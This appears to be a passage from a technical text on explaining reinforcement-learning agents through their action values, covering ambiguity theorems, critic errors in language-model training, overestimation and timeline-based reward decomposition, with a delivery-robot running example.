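The top two rows have the same hazard bar for opposite reasons. One robot will avoid the wet floor, while the other will drive straight across it, perhaps because the floor was dry throughout its training. A supervisor should stop only the second. Unless a robot has learned that crossing the wet floor is penalized, a hazard value of 0 doesn't mean that it will stay off. Rietz and colleagues make the same point about their obstacle, where a small bar can come from a robot that has learned to avoid the obstacle perfectly or from one that has not yet learned about the penalty.

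The task bars do differ, and a supervisor who knows the rewards, the map and the discount factor could use them to work out which future policy the values assume. A value of 9 is 10 × 0.9, so the delivery comes one step after "forward". A value of 8.1 is 10 × 0.9², so the delivery comes two steps after it. This works because the task is simpler than most real ones, with two routes of different lengths and no randomness.

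A robot that chose greedily from correct values would never take the short way, because at the junction it is worth 6 and the long way is worth 9. The third row gives the values the robot would relearn if a technician hard-coded the short turn. The robot still goes forward, but going forward is now worth only 0.4 more than returning to base. These values are correct forecasts for a policy that is not optimal, so a reader who assumed an optimal policy would wonder where the hazard came from.

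In the last row, the task value is 0.9 × (0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10) = 8.19 and the hazard value is 0.9 × 0.1 × (−4) = −0.36. On a chart, −0.36 looks like a slight hazard. Here it represents a one-in-ten chance of the full penalty, but a puddle that penalized every robot by 0.4 would produce the same bar.

### The value-ambiguity theorem

In *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) stated the objection as a theorem. They wanted to explain an action by the future states that the agent expects to follow from it. Their theorem states that nobody can work out those states afterwards from the action values in any Markov decision process with more than one optimal policy.

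The proof is a small example. An agent starts in state s₀ and makes two moves, with no discounting:

| State | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| s₀ | to s₁, reward 0 | to s₂, reward 0 |
| s₁ | reward 2, end | reward 1, end |
| s₂ | reward 1, end | reward 2, end |

The agent can collect a total reward of 2 by going up twice or by going down twice. Both actions in s₀ have a value of 2, and so does s₀ itself. Someone who sees only these values cannot tell which way the agent will go.

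The same example shows that a program cannot reliably predict an agent's behaviour from that of earlier agents with similar values, because two agents can have identical values here and take opposite paths. Yau and colleagues add that the values cannot be used to answer the contrastive question of which future states to expect if the agent picks one action over another. In s₀ both actions have a value of 2, and those numbers do not identify s₁ or s₂.

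The theorem is worded more broadly than its proof supports. If the delivery robot had two buttons that both drove it forward, it would have several optimal policies, but they would all follow the same path, so where it was going would be clear. The proof's example does show that no method can recover the expected path from values in every case, which is enough to refute a general claim that we can learn what an agent expects to happen from its values.

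### Recovering the path from more than the values

The theorem does not rule out finding the path using other information. In the two-move example, suppose the reader has the full table of action values, the map, and the program's rule for breaking ties. If the program takes whichever action comes first in its list, the agent goes up, reaches s₁ and goes up again. If it tosses a coin, each path has a probability of one half. The reader needs the tie-breaking rule because a greedy agent's values determine its policy except where actions tie.

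Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) point out in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that a policy alone does not give an agent's future actions, because they depend on states the agent has not reached yet. With a perfect model of the environment as well, one could compute the distribution of future actions exactly. A simulator can therefore provide this distribution, which the values cannot, but outside games and simulated tasks the simulator is usually an approximation.

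Chung and colleagues measured how much other information helps predict an agent's actions in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get them stuck for good. They trained a separate network to predict the agent's next five actions and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. For MuZero, an agent that searches through possible futures before each move, accuracy was 40% when the network was given only the current state and action. It rose to 87% when the network was also given the line of play that MuZero had examined most. MuZero searches again at every step and may change its plan, which is one reason the plan does not predict its actions perfectly. The researchers also simulated agents in learned models of the puzzle, some of which they deliberately made inaccurate. For predicting actions, the agents' internal plans were more reliable than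 the simulations.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) prove that in a finite, deterministic environment, the action values, the policy and the rewards together determine where every action leads, for almost all reward functions. Their method treats a reward as belonging to the state the agent enters. For each state, it adds the reward for entering to the discounted value of being there. It then matches each action's value to one of these totals to find the state that action leads to.

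In the delivery robot's building, the numbers are as follows:

| State entered | Reward + 0.9 × state value |
|---|---|
| Start | 7.29 |
| Junction | 8.1 |
| Corridor | 9 |
| Base | 5 |
| Delivered over the wet floor | 6 |
| Delivered from the corridor | 10 |

"Forward" has a value of 8.1, so it must lead to the junction. "Long" has a value of 9, so it must lead to the corridor. Because all six numbers are different, the whole map can be reconstructed this way. But in Yau and colleagues' example, s₁ and s₂ are both worth 2, so matching values cannot distinguish them.

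"Almost all reward functions" means that the exceptions have zero probability for rewards drawn at random from a continuous range. Designers choose round numbers instead, so the exceptions can still occur in practice. For example, if the only reward in a maze is at the exit, all squares at the same distance from the exit have the same value. Letcher and colleagues suggest breaking these ties by adding a little random noise to the rewards before training.

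Errors in the values can also make the matching fail. In the worst case, this happens once the errors reach half the smallest gap between two entries. For the delivery robot, the smallest gap is 0.81, between the start and the junction, so errors of about 0.4 could be enough to confuse the two.

Recovery is much harder when the environment involves chance, because an action may lead to several states and many different mixtures of those states can give the same average. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) defines two models of an environment as value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and functions. As the set grows, fewer models remain equivalent, until only the true one is left. Letcher and colleagues show that, in environments with chance, having as many reward functions as states is enough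 for recovery in almost all cases, but that one reward function can be too few even with the values for every possible policy and every discount factor.

Their experiments needed fewer reward functions than the theory requires. In a grid of four rooms, values for one goal were enough to recover the map almost perfectly when moves were reliable, four when wind sometimes pushed the agent off course, and 20 when the agent could be teleported at random. Reward decomposition supplies several value functions for the same policy, so it should make ties rarer. But even eight reward types are far fewer than the number of states in most tasks.

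An agent's network may also hold information about its plans that never appears in its values. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a Sokoban agent that has no explicit model of the puzzle. They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's activity, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes did far better than similar classifiers that saw only the board. The decoded directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets, and the researchers could steer the agent into following a different plan by altering this activity.

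Bush and colleagues thus recovered an agent's intended future after training, without a simulator. Yau and colleagues' argument is about what can be inferred from values, so it doesn't prove their broader claim that general after-the-fact explanations of this kind are impossible in traditional reinforcement learning. Bush and colleagues' probes do have limits, because they had to guess which concepts the agent might use, and Sokoban's grid made guessing fairly easy.

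Simulation estimates what the agent will do now, whereas Yau and colleagues wanted to know which future had shaped the values during training. The two can differ if the environment has changed since training, if the learning method is biased or if old experience remains in the replay buffer. For the robot that has not learned about the wet floor, a simulation with the real rewards would reveal a hazard that its values don't reflect. Yau and colleagues instead record the expected future states during training in a *belief map*.

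### The contrast action also has a future

When a display compares two action values, the forecast for the contrast action assumes that the agent takes that action once and then returns to its own policy. The person often had a different alternative in mind.

*Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent crossing a grid with traps, a forest and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The action value of "right" is not an answer, because the user is asking about a whole different policy, and after one step to the right the agent might go straight back to its usual route.

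Their method constructs that policy, which they call the *foil*. It adds a bonus to the agent's action values wherever an action matches the user's suggestion, and makes the bonus large enough for that action to win:

$$Q_{\text{foil}}(s,a) = Q_{\text{agent}}(s,a) + Q_{\text{user}}(s,a)$$

The bonus fades with distance from the current state, so the agent gradually returns to its normal behaviour. A simulator, or a learned model if there is none, then runs both policies for a number of steps. The answer lists the consequences that occur under only one policy, such as entering the forest or ending up next to the monster.

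The foil still depends on choices the user never sees, such as how quickly the bonus fades. The more slowly it fades, the longer the agent departs from its usual behaviour. But van der Waa and colleagues at least define what the agent would do after the contrast action, and a designer can show that definition beside the answer.

### Whether the values chose the action

For an agent with an actor and a critic, the first question is whether the values affected the choice of action. An engineer can test this by changing the values and seeing whether the action changes. If she swaps the values a deep Q-network gives to "forward" and "return to base", the robot turns round. If she deletes the critic from a trained actor–critic agent, the robot carries on as before. Removing a separate network trained to predict a finished controller's returns also leaves the robot's behaviour unchanged. That network's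 forecasts may be useful to a supervisor, but they did not cause the action.

This does not make the critic irrelevant. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, discuss a similar question about models of animal and human behaviour. Some researchers prefer *policy-gradient* models, which adjust a policy directly, because they seem to do without values. Fox and Loewenstein reply that such a model does not need values to act, but does need them to learn. The formula for improving a policy with adjustable parameters θ contains the action value:

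$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q_\pi(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big]$$

Here J is the expected return, and the gradient ∇ gives the direction in which to change the parameters to increase J. Training makes an action more or less likely according to its value. Using the immediate reward instead of the value would generally make the agent learn a worse policy.

A critic's value can therefore help explain how the robot came to behave as it does, but it is much weaker as an explanation of why the robot went forward just now. Each of the many training updates used the critic as it was at the time, while the displayed values come from the final version. Some policy-gradient methods have no final version to display. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, uses the return from each run as its estimate of the action's value and discards it after the update. Fox and Loewenstein call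 such values "volatile".

Actions can also have causes that no value reflects. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) describes a car that follows road signs. At one junction the sign points right, although the route to the left is just as short. The car turns right because of the sign, and the expected return can't explain this choice because it is 8 either way. The paper distinguishes explanations of an agent's behaviour from explanations of its outcomes and of predictions about those outcomes. A critic's output is a prediction, so it can accurately be captioned "expected return after this action". Captioning it "reason for this action" would require evidence about how the agent chose.

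### What to ask about the policy

Anyone who produces or judges a value-based explanation needs to know whose future behaviour the values describe, because it may not be that of the agent being explained. For example, some current training methods for language models score each step of a mathematical solution by having a model complete the solution from that point many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. *SCAN* and similar work call this model the completer.

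*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that this score estimates the chance of future success rather than whether the step is correct. According to *SCAN* (2025), the score measures the completer's own potential to reach the answer. A correct step can therefore score badly because the completer makes a mistake later, and a faulty step can score well if the completer corrects the error.

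*Rewarding Progress* (2024) deliberately uses a separate *prover* policy to score the steps of the model in training. The method rewards a step for improving the prover's chances of success, and even a prover weaker than the model can help the model improve. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests a version whose prover takes the best of four attempts by a reference model. A high score in such a system means that the step helped the prover, but the model in training might still have failed from there.

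For the agents discussed so far, the learning rule usually settles whose policy it is, and whether that policy is greedy or still exploring:

| How the values were learned | Later behaviour they forecast | When the agent on display may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, drQ | greedy choice at every later step | it still explores, or a safety system overrides it |
| SARSA, drSARSA | the training policy, random actions included | someone has switched exploration off |
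| HRA | a different policy for each reward type | whenever the types favour different actions |
| Critic trained on the actor's choices | the actor, with any randomness it had in training | it now always takes its most likely action |
| Predictor trained on a finished controller | that controller, after one chosen action | someone has since updated the controller |

The entries describe the values each rule is meant to learn, which the learned values may not match. They also assume that the agent departs from the policy only in the displayed action. If a person regularly overrides the robot at the junction, none of the values in the table predicts how the robot and the person will do together.

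It is harder to establish whether the policy is optimal. A high success rate is weak evidence, because the robot that always crosses the wet floor also delivers every parcel. Which policy is optimal also depends on the reward function and discount factor. With a low enough discount factor, the delivery robot's best policy is to turn back at once. A caption for the robot that takes the long way could therefore read: "Forward: task 8.1, hazard 0, if the robot then takes the highest-valued action at every step (the long way, then deliver); discount factor 0.9."

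## Checking whether the learned values are accurate

The values in a figure can be wrong even when the caption names the right policy and discount factor. The delivery robot's values were exact because its building is small enough to work them out by hand. A neural network only estimates the values, and an agent's good behaviour is weak evidence that those estimates are accurate.

### How an agent can act well on wrong values

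A greedy agent can choose the right action even if its value estimates are inaccurate, as long as they rank the actions correctly. The delivery robot would go forward whether its estimates for going forward and for the alternative were 8.1 and 5, 80 and 50, or −1 and −2.

An agent's value estimates often rank its actions correctly long before the estimates themselves are accurate. Consider an agent that stays in one state and at every step chooses between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0.9. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the correct action values are 100 and 99.9. If both estimates start at zero, one round of updates gives 1 and 0.9. The agent now chooses correctly, but its estimates are about a hundred times too small. After 100 rounds, the higher estimate has reached only about 63.

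In this example the difference between the actions is 0.1 from the first round on, because both estimates are wrong by the same amount. Shared errors cancel when a program subtracts one value from another, so a contrastive explanation can be right when the values are not. If e(s,a) is the error in the estimate for action a, the agent correctly prefers $a_1$ to $a_2$ as long as

$$e(s,a_2) - e(s,a_1) < Q_\pi(s,a_1) - Q_\pi(s,a_2)$$

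In Rietz and colleagues' navigation task, the hierarchical agent's action values were still fluctuating when its success rate was already 100%. Stopping training at another point, especially in the second half, could have produced an equally successful agent with a very different explanation.

Reward decomposition leaves even more room for unnoticed errors. The agent compares totals, so component errors that cancel out don't affect its behavior. Component values of 10.1 for task and −2 for hazard also give "forward" a total of 8.1, but the supervisor would see a hazard that does not exist.

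The critics in actor–critic agents can also have large errors. In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) trained simulated bodies to walk and hop with two widely used methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and TRPO (trust region policy optimization). The critic was trained to match a target computed partly from its own earlier estimates. On data held out from training, it matched this target well but missed the true values by about 50%. The critic was still useful, since agents trained with one earned almost ten times as much reward as agents trained without one.

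### Critics for language models

Many of the measurements from 2025 and 2026 concern language models that learn to solve mathematics problems. The state is the problem plus the text written so far, and an action adds one token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, with γ = 1. The state value is therefore the probability that the model will answer correctly. Adding a token leads to only one possible next state, so a token's advantage is the change in state value. Researchers can estimate this change from repeated continuations, as in the step scores described earlier.

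Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, did this for about 5,000 partial solutions to 1,000 problems, using 20 continuations for each reference value. On problems it had not seen, a PPO critic had an average error of 0.161. Using the model's average success rate on each problem as the value of all its partial solutions gave an error of 0.164. Some of both errors is noise, because the reference values have a standard error of up to 0.11. But the critic's outputs also clustered around each problem's average, so they contained little information about individual steps.

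With 256 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.03. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) used 256 in *Privy to the Foil* and found that a PPO critic's error generally grew as the solution progressed. At the last point tested, the mean squared error was about 0.15, a typical error of 0.39. At that point, the critic rated a partial solution from a successful attempt above one from a failed attempt 78% of the time. It was much worse at judging single steps. For the two kinds of step that made up about 90% of the solutions, changes in its output were almost uncorrelated with changes in the measured value.

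Learned values were no better at tracking the direction of change in tests by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*. Their PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint (a saved copy of the agent) and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, the model followed a correct step with the false claim that x = 0 was the only solution. The measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. The difficulty of measuring small changes does not explain the result. In a separate test with a fixed policy, a standard critic was right 50.5% of the time overall and 51.2% when the measured change stood out from the noise.

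Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, trace part of the problem to the training target. Every position in a solution gets the same target, the final outcome R. For predictions $v_1, \dots, v_T$ with mean $\bar v$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}(v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The last term penalizes any variation within a solution, even correct variation. With unlimited data, the true values would still give the lowest average loss, so the penalty makes the learned values less accurate when data are limited. Li and colleagues also found overly smooth values outside language tasks, in FrozenLake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes. The values became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew while the training settings stayed the same.

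New critic designs have helped, but not enough to make estimates for single steps trustworthy. Wang and colleagues' redesigned critic got the direction right 52.7% of the time in the fixed-policy test. Liang and colleagues gave the critic other attempts at the same problem, labelled as correct or incorrect. This raised its ranking accuracy at the last point from 78% to 94%, but the correlation for single steps was still only about 0.2.

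The models improved even though their critics were inaccurate. In Liang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary PPO raised a model's average score on five sets of competition problems from 14.2% to 43.5%. But using the same critic to explain why the model wrote a particular line would have been little better than guessing.

### Why values come out too high

Q-learning has a bias of its own because its target uses the highest estimate in the next state. Suppose two actions are both worth 9, and each estimate is 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 10 in three cases out of four and 8 in the fourth, which averages 9.5. With four such actions the average is 9.875. In general,

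$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[\hat Q(s,a)] \le \mathbb{E}\big[\max_a \hat Q(s,a)\big]$$

where $\hat Q$ is the noisy estimate. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) credits this argument to Thrun and Schwartz and notes that the bias can spread through the Bellman equation. Each update passes the excess, scaled by γ, to the state before.

*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, using one to pick the action and the other to value it. If an action is picked because one set overestimates it, the other set is unlikely to contain the same error. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the neural-network version cut overestimation by a factor of three to five on 49 Atari games. Many methods for continuous actions instead use the lower of two estimates. This tends to make values too low, because an estimate that is too low by chance is more likely to be the one used.

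*QSIM* (2026) reports that overestimation still occurs in QMIX, a method for training teams of agents. Its comparison of action values with actual returns shows a large positive bias building up during training.

Reward decomposition with drQ has the same problem. The next action may have the highest total partly because its hazard estimate happens to be too mild, so the hazard bars will tend to understate the danger. HRA's components are also inconsistent, a separate fault that inflates their sums even without noise.

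### The actions the agent does not take

Every contrastive explanation needs a value for an action the agent rejected, and this is usually the value the agent has the least data on. Suppose an agent chooses at random among four actions a tenth of the time and otherwise takes its preferred action. It then takes the preferred action on 92.5% of its visits to a state and each of the others on 2.5%, so it has 37 times as much data on the preferred action as on any one of the others.

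More training does not necessarily solve this. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proved that if an idealized agent in a very general environment learns to predict what happens under its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value. The result does not extend to policies the agent doesn't follow. If the agent wrongly believes that another policy is worse, it may never try that policy and so never discover the mistake.

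This makes the errors lopsided, because an agent tries the alternatives it overestimates and corrects those estimates, but avoids the ones it underestimates, so those errors remain. Suppose a jammed door spoiled the robot's only trip along the short way and left it with an estimate of 1 instead of 6. A greedy robot would never go that way again. The display would show the long way ahead by 8 when the real margin is 3, making the robot's choice look much clearer than it is.

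Neural networks can also change the value of an untried action when they learn about something else. Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, give a small example in which an agent chooses once between two paths:

| Path | True value after the choice | True value one step later |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | −1 |
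| Right | 2 | 3 |

The agent has to use one number for both the start of the left path and the end of the right path, and another for both the start of the right path and the end of the left path. If it goes right, it learns a value of 2 for the start of that path and 3 for the end. The start of the left path now also has a value of 3, so the agent switches to the left. There it learns 0 for the start and −1 for the end, which changes the value of the start of the right path to −1, so the agent never goes right again. Its values are correct everywhere it goes, but an explanation would show 0 for going left and −1 for going right, when the true value of going right is 2.

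In a neural network, the sharing is partial and harder to see. Young and Sutton warn that the values of rarely visited states can be "essentially arbitrary", even though the greedy choice often depends on them.

### Why the gaps are small

These errors would matter less if the right action were usually far ahead. In many tasks it is not, because the agent can undo a wasted step. Suppose the only reward is at a goal, and an agent steps away from it instead of towards it. An action value assumes that the agent follows its policy afterwards, so it steps back and carries on as before. It reaches the goal two steps late, and therefore

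$$Q(s,\text{away}) = \gamma^2\, Q(s,\text{towards})$$

For a reward of 10 that is ten steps away, the values are:

| Discount factor | Towards | Away | Gap | Gap as a share of the higher value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.87 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 19% |
| 0.99 | 9.14 | 8.95 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.91 | 9.89 | 0.02 | 0.2% |

At γ = 0.99, errors of 0.1 in each value can reverse their order. If the estimate for "towards" is 0.1 too low and the estimate for "away" is 0.1 too high, the estimates are 9.04 and 9.05.

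A small gap also means that one wrong choice lowers the expected return only slightly, which helps explain how agents with inaccurate values get good scores. Choices that the agent cannot undo tend to have larger gaps. At the robot's junction the gap is 3, so errors of 0.1 do not change its choice.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015) defines the *action gap* as the difference in value between the best and second-best actions. The paper changes the learning rule to widen this gap. If an action leaves the agent in the same state, the new rule assumes the agent will repeat that action, whereas the usual rule assumes it will switch to the best action. One of the tests was a simulated bicycle that the agent steers a hundred times a second, often for 50,000 steps or more, so each step contributes very little to success.

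The change lowers the values of poorer actions without changing which action is best, and related rules improved a deep Q-network's scores on Atari games. But it also changes what the values represent. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can eat cake, which may do lasting harm, or abstain. The ordinary value of eating is the value of eating once and then abstaining. Under the new rule, it is the value of eating until the harm occurs, and at γ = 0.99 the gap in value between eating and abstaining nearly doubles. A display that uses these values should not label them "expected return after this action".

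### Checking the values against simulated returns

If a simulator is available, an engineer can measure an action value directly:

1. Restore the simulator to the exact state in the explanation, including anything the display leaves out, such as speeds or flags for places already visited.
2. Force the chosen action. Start again from the same state for each contrast action.
3. Let the agent follow the policy named in the caption. If the values describe a policy that still explores, leave exploration on.
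4. Add up the rewards with the agent's own discount factor, separately for each reward type, then repeat and average.
5. Subtract the averages from the learned values, and compare the errors with the gap between the actions.
6. Repeat the test at several checkpoints, and for agents trained from different random seeds (the numbers that set the random choices in training).

For n runs with returns $G^{(1)}, \dots, G^{(n)}$, the estimate in step 4 is

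$$\hat Q_{\text{sim}}(s,a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G^{(i)}$$

Suppose the robot's display shows 8.6 for "forward" and 4.2 for "return to base", and simulation gives 8.1 and 5. The errors are +0.5 and −0.8. The actions are in the right order, but the displayed margin between them is 4.4 and the simulated one is 3.1. The engineer should test the components in the same way because errors in them may cancel in the total.

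When two actions have similar values, it takes many runs to tell which is better. If returns have a standard deviation of 2 and the actions' values differ by 0.18, it takes about 1,000 runs of each action to bring the standard error of the estimated difference down to 0.09. Using the same random events for both actions usually reduces the number. The engineer can also cut long runs short. Leike shows that, for rewards between 0 and 1, everything after n steps accounts for at most a fraction γⁿ of the largest possible value. At γ = 0.99 and 500 steps, that is 0.7%. Even so, checking can take a lot of computation. Wang and colleagues used about 5.9 million continuations to check two training methods at five checkpoints.

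In step 6, the engineer should compare errors rather than raw values, because two agents with different seeds may have learned different policies, in which case their values should differ. If a bar changes sign between checkpoints while the simulated returns stay the same, the bar reflects the state of training and isn't reliable evidence about the choice.

When the learned and simulated values disagree, the learned value explains the agent's choice and the simulated value predicts the result. For example, if a greedy robot takes the short way because it has learned a value of 11 for it, but the true value is 6, the supervisor should expect 6. A display should show both values if it has room.

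### Checking without a simulator

An engineer can partly check the learned values against logs from the running agent. For example, they can collect the situations in which the agent predicted a value of about 8 and see whether the returns that followed averaged about 8. This works only for the actions the agent took, and only if the policy has not changed since the logs were recorded.

*Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that a low *Bellman error* does not mean that the learned values are accurate. The Bellman error is the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation when the estimates are put into it. It is tempting to use as a check because the true values have a Bellman error of zero everywhere.

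A small Bellman error doesn't guarantee accurate values, partly because errors in neighbouring states can cancel. If every value is too high by 100, the Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is 100 − 0.99 × 100 = 1. An average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The other reason is missing data. Suppose the robot's log covers only trips from the start to the junction. Values of 18 for "forward" and 20 for the junction then satisfy the equation exactly, since 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18, even though the correct values are 8.1 and 9.

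Published charts can be unclear about whether they show the Bellman error or the difference between values and returns, so readers should check. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, plots the difference between action values and returns, but its discussion calls this the TD error, which is the Bellman error's counterpart for a single observed step.

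*Fitted Q-evaluation* makes better use of logged data. Like a deep Q-network, it computes its training targets from a frozen copy of its estimates, but the targets use the action that the policy would take next instead of the highest-valued one. Fujimoto and colleagues compared it with a method that minimizes the Bellman error directly. In one test, the log came from a simulated humanoid that took random actions half the time. The direct method had a mean squared Bellman error of 0.07, and its value estimates were off by 63% on average. Fitted Q-evaluation had a mean squared Bellman error of 484, and its estimates were off by 10% on average.

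Across five tasks, fitted Q-evaluation's value estimates were off by up to 11% when the logged data came from the policy being evaluated, and by 10% to 30% when half of the logged actions were random. At γ = 0.99, a wasted step changes the value by 2%. The method cannot identify the better of two actions whose values are this close unless its errors for the two largely cancel.

One rough check is to train several value functions from different seeds on the same log. If they disagree about which action is better, the explanation is not reliable. Agreement is weaker evidence, because they may all share the same bias or lack the same data. It is also useful to print, beside the contrast action's value, how often the agent has tried that action in similar states. If it never has, the value is an extrapolation, and only trying the action, where that is safe, can test it.

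## Showing when the expected rewards arrive

An action value doesn't show when each reward is expected, even if it is accurate and correctly split by kind of reward. At the delivery robot's starting point, the task values are 8.1 for "forward" and 5 for "return to base", and both hazard values are 0. Listed by time step, the discounted rewards are [0, 0, 8.1] for "forward" and [5, 0, 0] for "return to base". The list shows that the robot can collect a small reward now or a larger one two steps later. Which is worth more depends on the discount factor.

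Below the threshold found earlier, about 0.707, the robot turns back:

| Discount factor | "Forward" by time step | "Return to base" by time step | Greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | [0, 0, 8.1] | [5, 0, 0] | forward |
| 0.7 | [0, 0, 4.9] | [5, 0, 0] | return to base |
| 0.5 | [0, 3, 0] | [5, 0, 0] | return to base |

The base offers half as much task reward as the alternative, but offers it sooner. At γ = 0.7, the reward difference explanation for turning back is +0.1 for task and 0 for hazard, which wrongly suggests that the base offers slightly more task reward.

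The bars are more misleading at γ = 0.5. The short way is the better choice at the junction (6 against 5), so "forward" has a task value of 5 and a hazard value of −2. Returning to base has the same task value as "forward" and a hazard value 2 higher. A supervisor would conclude that the robot turned back to avoid the wet floor, even though the building has a dry route that the robot would take if the discount factor were higher.

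Such thresholds also occur outside this building example. In a toy task from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024), one policy is optimal for discount factors up to 0.43 and another for those between 0.43 and 0.87.

### Temporal Reward Decomposition

*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) introduces Temporal Reward Decomposition (TRD), which changes the value function so that it outputs a timeline of expected rewards. In the paper's example, a drone can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 or down past four coins worth 1 each. With γ = 0.95, the action values are 3.26 for up and 3.52 for down. The timelines are [0, 0, 0, 0, 3.26] for up and [0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81] for down. Both routes bring 4 points before discounting, so the drone goes down only because the coins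 come sooner. Reward decomposition would show coins on one route and a chest on the other, but not that timing is the reason for the choice.

For each action, the network outputs N + 1 numbers instead of one. The first N are the expected rewards on the next N steps, already discounted, and the last is everything after that:

$$\mathbf{q}_\pi(s,a) = \Big(\mathbb{E}[R_{t+1}],\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma R_{t+2}],\; \dots,\; \mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N-1} R_{t+N}],\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i R_{t+i+1}\Big]\Big)$$

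Each average assumes that the agent takes a in s and follows π afterwards. The averages add up to the ordinary action value, for the same reason that component values do. The agent uses this total to choose its action, but the timeline can't be recovered from the total.

The network learns by shifting timelines. A reward that is three steps away from the next state is four steps away from the current one. After taking a in s, receiving r and arriving in s′, the agent finds the action a* with the highest total in s′. Numbering the outputs from 0 to N, it then trains them towards

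$$\big(r,\; \gamma q_0(s',a^*),\; \dots,\; \gamma q_{N-2}(s',a^*),\; \gamma[q_{N-1}(s',a^*) + q_N(s',a^*)]\big)$$

The loss is the average squared error over the separate entries. With N = 2, the robot's timeline for "long" at the junction is [0, 9, 0]. Shifting it gives [0, 0, 0.9 × (9 + 0)] = [0, 0, 8.1] for "forward". The last entry covers all rewards two or more steps after this one, so showing that the delivery comes on exactly the third step requires N = 3.

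These targets add up to the ordinary Q-learning target. Every entry uses the same next action, as in drQ, so the whole timeline describes one policy. Towers and colleagues also tried training on the total alone, but the entries did not converge to the right timeline. That is unsurprising, because different timelines can have the same total, as [8.1, 0, 0] and [0, 0, 8.1] do.

A long timeline needs many outputs, so the method can group w steps into one entry. With w = 5, thirty steps fit into six entries. With N = 2 and w = 2, the drone's timelines become [0, 0, 3.26] and [0.95, 1.76, 0.81].

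A less obvious drawback of grouping is that the first entry uses w consecutive rewards from the replay buffer, which the agent may have collected while exploring or following an older policy. This may be why the retrained agents' values were closest to the originals with w = 1. Implementations of grouping should also follow the definition rather than the printed loss, which adds one reward too many to the first entry and omits the discounting within it.

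### Timelines for Atari agents

Towers and colleagues did not train their agents from scratch. They began with published deep Q-networks for three Atari games and trained new networks on the old agents' stored experience, with an extra loss term that kept the new agent's choices close to the old one's. The new agents then practised in the games. With N = 25 and w = 1, one training run per game gave these scores:

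| Game | Original agent | Retrained agent |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 386.9 | 399 |
| Space Invaders | 1,324 | 1,444 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,433 | 2,756 |

Adding the timeline therefore did not lower the score, although some of the gain may come from the additional training. Training ran about 10% slower, at 248 steps per second instead of 274, and took around seven hours on one graphics processor. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making*, says 4 million frames of training were needed, a tenth of what the original agents had. He suspects that the stored experience kept the separate outputs from diverging, so training from scratch might work less well.

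In one Space Invaders position, an agent with N = 40 predicted rewards at regular intervals of eight or nine steps, which fits the game's limit on how often it can shoot. The predictions for the first two rewards peaked sharply at 6 and 15 steps ahead, while the prediction for the fourth was spread over steps 30 to 40.

Comparing two timelines can also explain a small gap between action values. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the difference between the timelines for firing and doing nothing was one spike up and one spike down, after which the timelines matched. The expected reward was the same either way but came slightly later if the agent waited. Action gaps are small when, as here, a wasted step only delays the reward.

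An engineer can also use individual entries to see which parts of the screen affect a near reward and which affect a distant one. In one Breakout position, the ball mattered most for the reward one step ahead and the bricks for the reward 40 steps ahead. In a position near the end of a game, the ball mattered more for the distant reward, and Towers and colleagues could not explain why.

They checked the game scores and the total values but did not compare the separate entries with the rewards that arrived at each step. Errors in the entries can cancel in the total, just as errors in component values can. An engineer can check for this by averaging the rewards at each step across the simulated runs described earlier, instead of adding them up first.

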